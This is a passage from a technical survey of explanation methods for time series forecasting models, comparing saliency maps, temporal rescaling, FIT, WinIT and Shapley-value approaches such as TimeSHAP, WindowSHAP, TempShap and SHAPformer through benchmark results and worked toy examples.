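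Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, warned against using zero for this reason. They compared two alternatives on forecasters, the variable's average within the look-back window and its average over the whole series. They ranked the cells by occlusion, replaced the top one to ten with random draws from each variable's own values, and measured the average drop in the forecast. For an LSTM forecasting hourly household electricity use, on a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.086 with the series average, 0.069 with the window average and 0.000 for a random ranking.

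The series average did better in every comparison they made. One likely reason is that a window average, like Dynamask's moving average, leaves constants such as the household's identity unchanged. Occlusion worked much worse on their weakest forecaster, a small feedforward network. Its rankings there were close to random by a second measure, the share of inputs they had to remove to change the forecast by 10 percent.

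Plain gradients need no baseline, but they describe only small changes around the current input.

### The 2020 benchmark

The main evidence on whether such maps find the right variables is still the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, which tested classifiers rather than forecasters.

The researchers built artificial series, each a grid of 50 time steps by 50 variables. They filled the grid with noise, then added 1 to chosen cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew which cells held the evidence. In Middle Box the informative cells form a block in the centre, and in Moving Box the block's position varies between series. In Rare Time most variables are informative, but only for a short time. In Rare Feature a few variables are informative for most of the series. In other layouts the class depends on the signal's position, not its sign. Combining ten layouts with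 seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets, and the researchers added images of handwritten digits, with one axis treated as time.

They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a Transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. They then applied ten saliency methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and compared the results with random scores.

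For each map, they selected the cells that held the top 10 percent of the total score, then the top 20 percent, and so on. They calculated two measures:

- Precision is the share of the selected score that falls on informative cells.
- Recall is the share of the informative cells' total score that the selection captures.

They also calculated both measures separately along the time and variable axes. A time step counts as informative if any variable carries signal at that step, and a variable counts as informative if it carries signal at any step.

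The methods had a higher combined precision-recall score on the time axis than on the variable axis. On the variable axis, recall was very high but precision was very low, because the methods gave high scores to nearly every variable in an important step. For example, if 5 of the 50 variables carry signal at one step and a map marks all 50 equally, the map identifies the right step and has a recall of 1 on the variable axis, but its precision there is only 0.1.

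The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method, and no method was clearly best. Removing a method's top-ranked input cells lowered the LSTM's accuracy about as fast as removing random ones. A steep fall in accuracy was also a poor sign that a saliency map was correct, because the methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

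A network does not have to use every informative cell. In Middle Box, hundreds of cells carry the same signal, so a faithful map could omit many of them and have lower recall. Redundancy does much less to explain low precision, because the falsely marked variables contained only noise.

### Time and variables on one grid

The researchers attribute the failure to conflating the time and variable axes, and they ran two controls to support this. In the first, they treated the grid as an image and trained an ordinary image network on it, with filters that move along both axes. The image network's gradients were highest for cells that were informative on both axes, whereas the TCN's gradients mostly followed the time axis.

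In the second control, they rearranged each 28 × 28 digit into one series of 784 steps or two series of 392 steps. The TCN's maps were readable with one variable but harder to read with two. They conclude that maps work when the input has only one kind of axis and fail when it has both a time axis and a variable axis. They do not recommend treating time series as images, since this can make the network less accurate. They say the exact mathematical mechanism is an open question.

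Part of the reason may be the first layer. A TCN or a Transformer usually begins by combining all the variables at a time step into hidden values, hₖ(t) = Σ_d Wₖ(d)·x(t,d), with the same weights W at every step. By the chain rule, the gradient for variable d at time t is Σₖ Wₖ(d)·∂f/∂hₖ(t). All the variables in a time step share the factor ∂f/∂hₖ(t), so when it is large, most of them get a large gradient, whether or not their values carry any signal. The small filters of an image network read only a few neighbouring variables at a time, so gradients in that network can differ more across variables. The first layer can't be the whole explanation, because methods that don't use gradients had similar trouble.

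Forecasting models use the same kinds of layers, so they probably have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues cited the finding in 2026 as a weakness of saliency methods for forecasting. But the benchmark includes no forecasting models, and the class labels its models predict are a coarser output than a number for each hour of the next day.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding time steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the time steps first and the variables afterwards. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing saliency method:

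1. Compute the ordinary map for the input.
2. For each time step t, set all variables at t to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. The total is the time score.
3. If the time score is below a threshold, give every variable at t a score of 0 and go to the next step.
4. Otherwise, set one variable at a time to zero, compute the map again, and add up the changes in the same way. The total is the variable score.
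5. Multiply the time score by the variable score to get the score for the cell.

In step 4 of the published pseudocode, the comment describes zeroing the variable only at time t, but the formula zeroes it throughout the window. The reported amount of computation fits the comment.

The procedure computes T + T·(1 − α)·N maps for T time steps and N variables, where α is the share of steps that the threshold skips. The 50 × 50 grid needs 2,550 maps without skipping and 300 if the threshold skips 90 percent of the steps. A faster version zeroes each time step once across all variables and each variable once across all steps, which takes T + N maps, or 100 for the same grid. Its scores are products of one number per step and one number per variable, so the variables rank the same at every step, and it can't show, for example, that temperature mattered most in the morning and the holiday flag in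 the evening.

With a TCN and plain gradients, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box. DeepSHAP, the best unscaled method in the comparison, scored 0.344 and 0.288. Judged by eye, rescaling also improved most other methods, though not SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Precision on Middle Box rose only from 0.328 to 0.381, and a perfect map would score 1. In the standard version of that dataset, more than 35 percent of the cells are informative, so a random selection would have a precision of about that level.

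Plain gradients are also a poor choice for some forecasters. In Q and R, the gradient of every cell is a constant, so setting cells to zero never changes the map and every rescaled score is 0. The same happens with any linear forecaster. Integrated gradients avoids this, but multiplying the two scores exaggerates the contrast between cells. In Q, temperature contributes 6 and load contributes 2, but their rescaled scores are 36 and 4. The ranking is still correct, but the scores are not shares of the forecast.

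### Effects at the moment of change

Some models update their prediction with every new time step, such as a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of death each hour. For these, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, ask which new readings explain the latest change in the prediction. Their method, FIT, uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when they are the same. The score for a set of variables S at time t is

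score = KL(new ‖ old) − KL(new ‖ partial)

Here "old" is the prediction before the readings at time t arrived, "new" is the prediction with all of them, and "partial" is the prediction with only the readings in S. If S alone explains the whole change, the second term is 0 and the score is at its maximum. The score is 0 if S explains none of the change, and negative if S alone would move the prediction further from its new value.

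FIT fills in the missing readings to calculate the partial prediction. A generative network trained on the same series samples plausible values for them, given the past and the readings in S, and FIT averages the model's predictions over the samples. FIT can also score several variables together. If the resort's forecaster P gave a probability distribution, the temperature alone might explain little, because the generator would often fill in an ordinary working day. The temperature and the flag together would explain the whole effect.

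The researchers tested FIT on State, a dataset like the one in Dynamask's hidden-state test. They counted an observation as important only if the state changed at that moment. FIT scored 0.798 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, and the other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.57. The gradient and attention methods found the right variable in each state but kept marking it for as long as the state lasted.

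This is almost the reverse of the 2020 benchmark, where the methods found the important time steps but missed the important variables. The definition of importance explains part of the difference. In State, the label at every step depends on the current value of the variable tied to the current state, so marking that variable throughout the state is a reasonable account of what the model uses. FIT's scores are better for someone who wants to know what changed the prediction.

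### Effects that arrive late

FIT gives a reading credit only for a change in the prediction at the same time step. Tonekaboni and colleagues mention delayed effects as a possible extension. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, built a method for them called WinIT. It first measures i(a, b), the change in the prediction at time b when a variable is unknown from time a up to b. A generator fills the gap using only data from before a. The score of the single reading at time a is then

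score(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

Suppose a spike at hour 3 changes the prediction at hour 5. Hiding hours 3 to 5 changes the prediction a lot and hiding hours 4 and 5 changes it little, so hour 3 gets a high score. Hiding hours 2 to 5 has about the same effect as hiding hours 3 to 5, so hour 2 scores close to 0. Comparing the effects of hiding two stretches also addresses a weakness of occlusion, which underrates a slowly changing variable because its neighbouring readings are redundant. WinIT then averages the scores over the predictions in a window after the reading.

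One test used series in which the label changes two steps after a spike. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.996 for WinIT, 0.421 for integrated gradients, 0.005 for occlusion and 0.002 for FIT. FIT scored 0.803 when the label changed immediately. WinIT needs a window long enough to cover the delay, and in this test its score levelled off once the window reached three steps.

On intensive-care records, integrated gradients mostly marked recent readings as important. Leung and colleagues suggest that this is because gradients in recurrent networks tend to shrink as they pass back through many steps (vanishing gradients). A gradient map can therefore be biased across time steps as well as across variables.

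*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested FIT and WinIT on a forecaster that adds fixed multiples of the last two values of a series. Both methods gave the earlier value a score of 0, although the forecaster uses it. Gradient methods detected the earlier value's effect but gave false credit in another case, where one value completely determined the next.

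### WinTSR on recent forecasters

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) adapts temporal saliency rescaling to forecasting. It keeps the two steps but measures the change in the forecast instead of the change in a saliency map. For each time step in the window, it replaces all variables and records how far the forecast moves. It then replaces each cell separately, records the change again, and multiplies this change by the one for the whole time step. The replacement values are random draws from a normal distribution, which suits standardised inputs. The method produces a separate map for each step of the forecast horizon.

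This takes 96 + 480 = 576 altered inputs for a window of 96 hours and five variables. Explaining iTransformer's forecasts on an electricity dataset took 6.3 minutes with WinTSR and about 1,000 minutes with the original rescaling method, which reran integrated gradients for every altered input.

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on five models that forecast the next 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic: a linear model, a convolutional network, a recurrent network, iTransformer, and a model built on a pretrained language model. They ran deletion and keep-only tests on each explanation with the top 5, 7.5, 10 and 15 percent of cells and averaged the results. The table shows iTransformer's deletion score (higher is better), then its keep-only score (lower is better).

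| Method | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 / 14.5 | 10.8 / 21.3 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 10.7 / 16.3 | 9.3 / 22.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.1 / 24.8 | 13.4 / 24.8 |
| Original rescaling with integrated gradients | 7.7 / 16.4 | 9.6 / 22.6 |
| WinIT | 8.8 / 17.4 | 6.3 / 25.7 |
| Dynamask | 3.9 / 20.5 | 3.8 / 27.9 |

WinTSR had the best average rank over the five forecasters on both datasets, and plain occlusion came second. The gap is modest, so most of WinTSR's success seems to come from replacing cells and measuring the forecast directly. Integrated gradients had the highest deletion scores for iTransformer but poor keep-only scores. Removing the cells it ranked highest changed the forecast a lot, but those cells alone could not reproduce it.

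The benchmark is welcome because it uses current forecasters, but it hardly tests whether a method finds the right variable. Each dataset's five inputs are the target's own history and four calendar values (month, day, hour and day of the week). The maps mostly showed high scores for the latest hour and the same hour on the previous day, which are findings about time steps rather than variables. The benchmark also has no random ranking for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each score any selection of cells would get. WinTSR replaces only one hour at a time, so like occlusion it can underrate a slowly changing variable.

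### Effects that cancel each other

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue that the usual deletion test is unfair to methods that give both positive and negative scores. The test removes all the top-ranked cells at once, so effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose four cells contribute +5, −4, +2 and +1 to a forecast. Ranking them correctly by size puts +5 and −4 first, and removing both changes the forecast by only 1. A worse ranking that puts +2 and +1 first changes it by 3 and so scores better on the test. The German load forecast for 7 January also combined opposing effects.

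Their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) removes the cells one at a time, in order of absolute score, and adds up the absolute changes:

CPD = Σₖ |f(x without the top k cells) − f(x without the top k + 1 cells)|

For a classifier, the measure adds up the changes over all class probabilities. In the example, the perfect ranking now gets 5 + 4 = 9 and the poor one gets 3. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked cells first, and a good explanation should have a small total.

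They showed the effect on a classifier that predicts deaths in intensive care. Removing the 10 percent of readings with the largest absolute integrated gradients changed 2.6 percent of the predictions. Ranking the same integrated gradients by signed value and removing the top 10 percent changed 14.5 percent, compared with 7 percent for ExtremalMask. On CPD, where higher is better, the absolute ranking scored 0.342, the signed ranking 0.248 and ExtremalMask 0.204.

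The choice of test can reverse a comparison. On this kind of mortality task, Leung and colleagues removed the 50 readings each method ranked highest for each patient. They reported that the classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.099 for WinIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues also removed 50 readings, but their CPD scores were 0.020 for WinIT and 0.342 for integrated gradients. Cancellation is only one difference between the tests. Leung and colleagues replaced each removed reading and all later ones with the previous value, which erases more data when a method marks early readings. They acknowledge this bias, and the gradient methods did relatively better under their other replacement rules.

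TIMING modifies integrated gradients, which scales every cell down to zero together. That scaling preserves the relations between time steps and can produce windows unlike any in the training data. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values while it scales the rest, and averages over many random choices. In forecaster P, the temperature would score 6 whenever the flag stays at 1 and 3 whenever both shrink together, so its average would fall between 3 and 6. In R, it would always score 3. TIMING could therefore tell apart two forecasters that integrated gradients cannot, but its scores no longer add up to the forecast.

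On the mortality task, TIMING's CPD was 0.366, and keeping random single cells instead of segments gave at most 0.354. Both are small improvements on the 0.342 from integrated gradients, with standard errors of about 0.02. The gain was much larger on a dataset of boiler sensor readings, where TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients 0.752.

On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset in which researchers had planted the cells to be found, TIMING had a recall of 0.434, compared with 0.745 for ExtremalMask. Jang and colleagues argue that a network may not use the planted cells, so CPD is closer to what the model does. That objection is fair, but a high CPD shows only that the top cells move the output. Zheng and colleagues give some independent support for integrated gradients, which scored higher than both WinIT and Dynamask on three classification datasets where the relevant cells were known.

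Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method could inflate its CPD score by alternating positive and negative cells. With a classifier, this can keep the probability away from 0 and 1, where further removals change it little. They tested CPD only on classifiers, but it can be applied to forecasts by replacing the change in probability with the absolute change in the forecast. Ozyegen and colleagues had already dealt with cancellation more simply for forecasters, by removing the cells that raised the forecast in one run and the cells that lowered it in another, and reporting two scores.

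## Dividing a forecast among variables and time steps with Shapley values

Occlusion's scores for resort forecaster P added up to more than the forecast, and its scores for the two matching thermometers were both 0. Shapley values avoid both problems because they always add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among its players. To explain a forecast, we treat the parts of the input as the players and the forecast as the winnings.

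### The formula

Let N be a set of n players. Let v(S) be the forecast when only the players in the group S are present and baseline values replace the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The last bracket is the change in the forecast when player i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore averages player i's effect over every order in which the players could join.

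The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a forecast among players, such as variables or time steps, that has four properties. The scores add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. Two players that change the forecast equally when added to any group of the others get the same score. A player that never changes the forecast gets 0. If a forecaster is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

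In forecaster P, the load at hour 4 adds 2 whenever it joins. Of the temperature at hour 3 and the holiday flag, whichever joins first adds nothing and the other then adds 6. Both orders are equally common, so these two inputs each get a Shapley value of 3.

| Forecaster | Inputs scored | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.5·L4 + 2·T3·H3 | T3, H3 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Q = 0.5·L4 + 2·T3 | T3, H3 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
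| R = 0.5·L4 + T3 + 3·H3 | T3, H3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Two thermometers, 2·max(A, B) | A, B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

P and R now get the same scores, even though without a holiday the temperature adds nothing in P and 3 in R. The thermometers also get 3 each. Scores of 3 and 3 can therefore mean that two inputs multiply, that they add, or that either can replace the other.

Comparing the two columns recovers some of this information. Occlusion is higher than the Shapley value when the inputs have an effect only in combination, and lower when they can replace each other. With two players, the gap is half the interaction. With many players, interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that an input has no interactions.

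### What counts as a player

The formula works for any division of the input into players, and the division determines what the scores can show. The table gives the scores for forecaster P under four divisions.

| Players | Number of players | Possible groups | Non-zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, all variables together | 4 | 16 | Hour 3: 6, hour 4: 2 |
| Whole variables | 3 | 8 | Load: 2, temperature: 3, flag: 3 |
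| Two-hour windows of each variable | 6 | 64 | Hours 3–4 of load: 2, of temperature: 3, of flag: 3 |
| Single cells | 12 | 4,096 | L4: 2, T3: 3, H3: 3 |

The scores for hours are the same for P, Q and R, as the time profile in the first section was. The scores for whole variables distinguish Q from P and R but do not show when anything happened.

Cell scores give the most detail, but adding them up for each variable can give different results from scoring whole variables. Suppose a forecaster adds 6 only if the temperature is high at both hours 2 and 3 and the flag is on. With cells as players, each of the three cells gets 2, so temperature gets 4 in total and the flag gets 2. With whole variables as players, temperature and the flag get 3 each. Neither answer is wrong, but a statement such as "temperature accounts for two thirds of the effect" depends on the choice of players as well as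 on the forecaster.

The number of groups doubles with every added player, so the 336 cells of the Jena weather window form 2³³⁶ groups, far too many to evaluate. The methods below merge players, sample groups, or do both.

### Time steps as players: TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, explained a recurrent network that detects stolen bank accounts from a client's history of logins, payments and changes to settings. They computed separate scores for events, variables and cells, using training averages as the baseline. They estimated the scores with KernelSHAP, which runs the model on randomly chosen groups of players and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

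The median history had about 139 events, and TimeSHAP could evaluate only 32,000 of the roughly 2¹³⁹ groups of events. It therefore merges old events into a single player. To choose which events to merge, it works back from the latest event, splits the history into an older and a newer part at each point, and computes the two parts' Shapley values, which requires only four groups per split. It stops at the first split where the older part's Shapley value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.025, the median number of players fell to 14.

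Merging also made the scores more stable. Over ten runs, their standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean. That is still a lot of variation, although small scores probably account for much of it. Anyone who uses sampled Shapley values should repeat the calculation with a different random seed before interpreting the ranking.

Scoring over 2,000 cells separately would take too much computation, so TimeSHAP scores cells separately only where an important variable meets an important event and groups the rest. In one flagged history, the amount of the latest payment contributed 0.21 to a fraud score of 0.57. This shortcut can miss a variable that raises the output at one time and lowers it at another, because its total contribution may be close to zero.

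Among the variables, the client's age had a high score, and a later audit found that the model raised more false alarms for older clients. Two other variables scored exactly 0, and Bento and colleagues found that each had the same value in every history. Comparing against an average baseline cannot show whether a model uses such an input, as with the holiday flag in the section on masks.

Merging old events works well when their influence fades. A load forecaster may depend heavily on the same hour a week earlier. The older part would then keep a high score, and the method could merge little. Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP only on this classifier.

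### Windows as players: WindowSHAP

Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022), in *WindowSHAP*, criticised TimeSHAP for assuming that the earliest steps matter least. This is only partly fair, since TimeSHAP checks the older part's score before merging it. However, the check can fail when old effects cancel. WindowSHAP instead groups neighbouring time steps within each variable, so a player might be "heart rate, hours 1 to 10", and divides each window's score equally among its steps. In forecaster P, a temperature window covering hours 3 and 4 gets 3, so each hour gets 1.5, although P ignores the temperature at hour 4.

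There are three ways to place the windows:

- **Stationary** windows have a fixed length and do not overlap.
- **Sliding** windows move along the series in steps. At each position, every variable has two players, the part inside the window and the part outside. A time step's score is an average over the windows that contain it.
- **Dynamic** windows start with each variable's whole history. The method halves any window whose score is above a threshold, and repeats this until no window exceeds it or the number of windows reaches a limit.

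For a model with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, WindowSHAP cut computing time by 80 percent by merging ten steps at a time. The researchers tested it on three clinical classifiers by altering the highest-ranked inputs and measuring how much the model's loss rose. WindowSHAP mostly did as well as or better than KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, although KernelSHAP was slightly ahead in one test.

Positive and negative scores of neighbouring steps can cancel within a window. Nayebi and colleagues see this as an advantage because they take it as a sign that the window doesn't matter, which is reasonable if the small scores are noise. But a window in which one hour raises the forecast by 3 and another lowers it by 3 also gets 0, and the dynamic version would never split it.

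Where to cut the series therefore matters. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) uses four classifiers to compare eight ways of cutting a series into segments, and adjusts the scores for segment length. Otherwise, every step in a long segment would get the whole segment's score, and the scores would no longer add up to the correct total.

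### Cells as players: TempShap

TempShap, which Zhao and colleagues developed, makes every cell a player. It divides up the forecast's accuracy instead of the forecast:

1. For any group of cells S, keep those cells and replace the others with their variable's training average.
2. Run the forecaster, and for each horizon step compute v(S) = −(actual value − forecast from S)².
3. Start with every cell replaced. Restore the cells one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes v at every horizon step.
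4. Do the same in the reverse order and average the two results for each cell.
5. Repeat with more random orders and average again.

Averaging an order with its reverse makes the estimate more accurate because it splits the joint effect of any two cells evenly between them. In forecaster P, a single order gives the whole joint effect of 6 to either the temperature or the flag, and the reverse order gives it to the other, so each gets exactly 3 on average. A joint effect of three or more cells still leaves some sampling error. For a linear forecaster, the squared error involves only single cells and pairs, so one order and its reverse give exact scores. The researchers confirmed this on three datasets with DLinear, a linear forecaster. Two unrelated orders, which take the same amount of computation, left errors of 30 to 67 percent.

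These scores are for the error, and they can differ from scores for the forecast, as in the first section. Suppose forecaster Q predicts 8 and the actual load is also 8. The squared error falls from 64 with every cell blank to 0 with every cell filled in. The temperature gets 48 of this improvement and the load at hour 4 gets 16. If the actual load is 2 instead, the temperature gets −24 and the load at hour 4 gets −8, because together they pushed the forecast too high.

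TempShap then summarises the scores in two profiles for each variable. The when-profile averages the variable's absolute scores at each past time step over many forecasts and all horizon steps. The horizon-profile averages them at each future step over all past steps. Both ignore the sign, so a variable that often made forecasts worse can look as important as one that improved them.

#### Tests with known answers

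In the first section's test, with signals centred on steps 9 and 17, TempShap placed them at 9.4 and 16.4. PAX-TS, a method described below that needs less computation, placed them at 9.4 and 15.2. The method that scored blocks of time in that test was a version of WindowSHAP whose windows cover all variables at once, so it could not rank variables. The original WindowSHAP gives each variable its own windows, so it could have ranked them.

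In a second test, two of the eight variables were noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when they removed both copies, then checked how much of that drop each method credited to the pair.

| Correlation between the copies | Cell Shapley values | Removing one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104 ± 8% | 50 ± 3% |
| 0.80 | 109 ± 10% | 42 ± 8% |
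| 0.20 | 72 ± 47% | 84 ± 32% |

Redundancy causes the gap. When the copies have little in common, the two methods are too close to separate.

However, the result depends on the choice of players. With whole variables as players, the pair's Shapley values summed to 347 percent of its joint value, and the split between the two copies varied widely between training runs. Zhao and colleagues point out that removing a variable's whole history at once can produce a very unusual input when its near-copy is still there. Shapley values always add up to the right total over all players, but the total for any one pair may not be sensible.

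#### Results on real data

The researchers also ran a deletion test on three datasets with three kinds of forecaster, training each combination three times. When they replaced deleted cells with averages, TempShap's ranking beat the ranking from removing one cell at a time in 26 of the 27 runs and the PAX-TS ranking in 24. When they instead estimated the deleted values from the remaining cells, it beat them in only 11 and 3 runs, respectively. TempShap replaces cells with averages, so the first test may have favoured it, much as GRAIL did best when the test removed inputs in GRAIL's own way. The results do not show that TempShap's ranking is better in general.

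Most of the when-profiles on real data were nearly flat. In a window with steps numbered 0 to 23, a flat profile has its centre at 11.5, and the centres for the nine forecasters ranged from 11.4 to 14.3. The profiles may be flat because each one combines all horizon steps, and the forecast for the next hour may depend on different past hours than the forecast for tomorrow evening. A centre near the middle of the window is little help in identifying when a variable mattered.

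Forecasters with different top-ranked variables don't necessarily rely on different information. In forecasts of the temperature in Jena, the most important variable was potential temperature for two of the networks and air density for the linear model, but both variables are closely related to the temperature.

TempShap's payoff, rather than its scoring of cells, limits it to explaining past forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues used the forecast itself as the payoff, the centres of the when-profiles moved by at most 0.3 steps. Forecasters could use that version to explain a forecast when they issue it.

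### Small changes instead of removal: PAX-TS

*PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) does not use Shapley values, but measures how the forecast responds to small changes in the input. It raises or lowers the series around one time step by 1, 5 or 10 percent, and changes the neighbouring steps by less to keep the series smooth. For each of these six alterations, it divides the change in the forecast by the size of the change in the input, then averages the results.

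The user chooses which property of the forecast to measure, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at 3 p.m. This helps answer questions like "what would raise tomorrow's peak?", which a score for the whole forecast cannot. Measuring how each forecast step responds gives a heat map with past steps on one axis and future steps on the other. Applying the method to one variable at a time also shows which input variables affect which forecast variables. On electricity transformer data with seven variables, it showed that one variable affected iTransformer's forecasts of two others more strongly than their own histories did.

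The heat maps can also help diagnose a weak forecaster. Kreuzer and colleagues sorted 60 maps, from six forecasters on ten datasets, into types. In 24 maps, the forecast responded almost only to the last time step, and the forecasters' average error was 96 percent of a naive benchmark's. In 12 maps with clear seasonal diagonals, the average error was 42 percent of the benchmark's.

Like a gradient, the score describes small changes near the current input. In forecaster P, ignoring the smoothing, raising the temperature from 3 to 3.3 raises the forecast by 0.6, a ratio of 2. Raising the flag from 1 to 1.1 also raises it by 0.6, a ratio of 6. These ratios are the gradients from the previous section, and they depend on units in the same way. A flag of 1.1 is also not a possible value. On a working day the flag is 0, and a percentage change leaves it at 0, so the method cannot show how a holiday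 would have changed the forecast. The smoothing also spreads influence to neighbouring hours, which may be one reason PAX-TS placed the later planted signal less accurately than TempShap.

### Readable features as players: TsSHAP

A planner may find "sales in the same week last year" easier to understand than a score for a cell 52 steps back. Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023), in *TsSHAP*, explain forecasts in such terms by training a second model to imitate the forecaster:

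1. Run the forecaster at many points in the past and collect its forecasts.
2. For each forecast, compute readable features from the history, such as the value a year earlier, the average of the last six weeks, the day of the week, or whether the date is a holiday.
3. Train a tree-based model to predict the forecaster's output from these features.
4. Compute the Shapley values of the features in the tree-based model, which a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP can do.

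The first tests of TsSHAP used simple forecasters whose logic was known. One repeated the value from 52 weeks earlier, and TsSHAP gave that value the most credit. Another averaged the last six values, and TsSHAP ranked their average first. TsSHAP can also explain a stretch of the forecast, for example, why the next four weeks look high.

The explanation describes the imitation, so its accuracy depends on how closely the imitation matches the forecaster. On weekly jeans sales, the imitation differed from the forecast by about 1 percent for the simplest forecaster and 10 percent for the six-week average. Raykar and colleagues found that the match tended to worsen with more complex forecasters. They did not test a deep network, although they expect the method to work for one. Even when the two models match closely, they may use different inputs. If the day of the week and last week's load predict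 the forecast equally well, the trees could use one while the forecaster uses the other. The method also explains only one target series at a time, though it can include accompanying variables such as discounts.

### A forecaster that accepts missing inputs: SHAPformer

All the methods so far have to replace absent inputs. Random replacement takes a lot of computation and can create impossible inputs, such as a window in which Monday midnight is followed by Friday noon. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHAPformer, a forecaster that avoids replacement because it can run without some of its inputs.

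SHAPformer leaves a missing element out of the attention average by setting its score to minus infinity. Softmax then gives it a weight of 0, so nothing from it reaches the later layers. An ordinary Transformer might behave erratically when inputs are missing, so in every training example the researchers hide each past day of load and each accompanying variable with 50 percent probability.

Each player is a large group of inputs. In the load dataset, each of the seven past days of load is one player, and so is each of the six accompanying variables, which makes 13 players and 8,192 possible combinations of them. SHAPformer evaluates every combination, so the scores are exact for these players. It uses a variant of Shapley values called Owen values, which first treat the past load as one player alongside the other variables and then divide its score among the seven days.

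In the 2026 *Nature Communications* version of their paper, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues compared SHAPformer with an ordinary Transformer explained by three standard methods. Importance error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a method's importance scores and the correct ones on artificial data.

| Method | Seconds per explanation, load data | Seconds per explanation, artificial data | Importance error |
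|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 137 | 252 | 11.1 |
| PermutationSHAP | 484 | 1,124 | 8.0 |
| WindowSHAP | 3.5 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| SHAPformer | 0.6 | 21.9 | 1.6 |

PermutationSHAP uses random joining orders, as TempShap does. With a week of hourly load history and the week to be forecast, it needs about 4.4 million model runs to explain one forecast. Much of the speedup comes from grouping, since WindowSHAP is more than 100 times faster than PermutationSHAP. SHAPformer was slower than WindowSHAP on the artificial data, which has 14 players instead of 13 and used a larger network.

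The importance error is hard to interpret because the methods explain different networks. The correct scores come from applying Shapley values to the process that generated the data, but the ordinary Transformer may have learned other relations, so a method could explain that Transformer accurately and still have a large error.

On the real load data, SHAPformer relied mainly on the past load, while the ordinary Transformer relied more on the hour and the day of the week. Their forecast errors were almost the same, at 266 megawatts for SHAPformer and 263 for the Transformer. An operator who expects the weekly load pattern to change would want to know which network is in use. SHAPformer's importance scores varied by one to two percentage points between training runs, about twice as much as those of the standard methods.

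SHAPformer scores load day by day but gives each accompanying variable a single score for two weeks of values, so the scores cannot separate yesterday's temperature from tomorrow's. Hiding a past day's load also hides the other variables for that day, which Hertel and colleagues assume has a negligible effect on the scores.

### Cost and choice of method

The number of forecaster runs is the most useful measure of computation, because published running times come from different machines and models. The table shows this number for one forecast from 24 past hours of 14 variables, assuming that a single baseline value replaces each absent input.

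| Method | What gets a score | Runs of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 336 cells | 337 |
| PAX-TS with six alterations | 336 cells | 2,017 |
| Exact Shapley values for variables | 14 variables | 16,384 |
| TempShap with 32 pairs of orders | 336 cells | 21,568 |
| TimeSHAP with its authors' sampling limit | 24 hours | Up to 32,000 |
| Exact Shapley values for hours | 24 hours | 16,777,216 |

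Averaging over 100 random replacements instead of using one baseline value would multiply the number of model runs by up to 100. Each run forecasts all 24 future hours, so scoring all of them takes no more runs than scoring one.

To rank up to about 15 variables, it is practical to compute exact Shapley values with each whole variable as a player, which avoids sampling error. Merging near-identical variables into one player is safer. TimeSHAP suits long, irregular histories in which old events lose influence. WindowSHAP is better for regular series in which neighbouring hours move together, and if its windows follow natural periods, it can attribute part of a forecast to an input such as yesterday afternoon's temperature.

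TempShap is most useful for studying past errors when the window is short and the exact hour matters. PAX-TS needs less computation and is better suited to testing how a small change in the input would alter a forecast's peak or trend, provided the inputs are continuous. TsSHAP suits readers who want explanations in terms of last year's sales and holidays, but they should first check how closely its surrogate model reproduces the original forecasts.

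SHAPformer suits a team that expects to explain many forecasts and has not yet chosen a forecaster, because it cannot explain an existing network. On the load data, it took 3.46 hours to train, against 0.26 hours for the ordinary Transformer. Each explanation then takes about 2.9 seconds less than with WindowSHAP, which makes up for the extra training time after roughly 3,900 explanations. A team that explains a new forecast every hour would reach that point in a little over five months.

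## Finding which inputs act together

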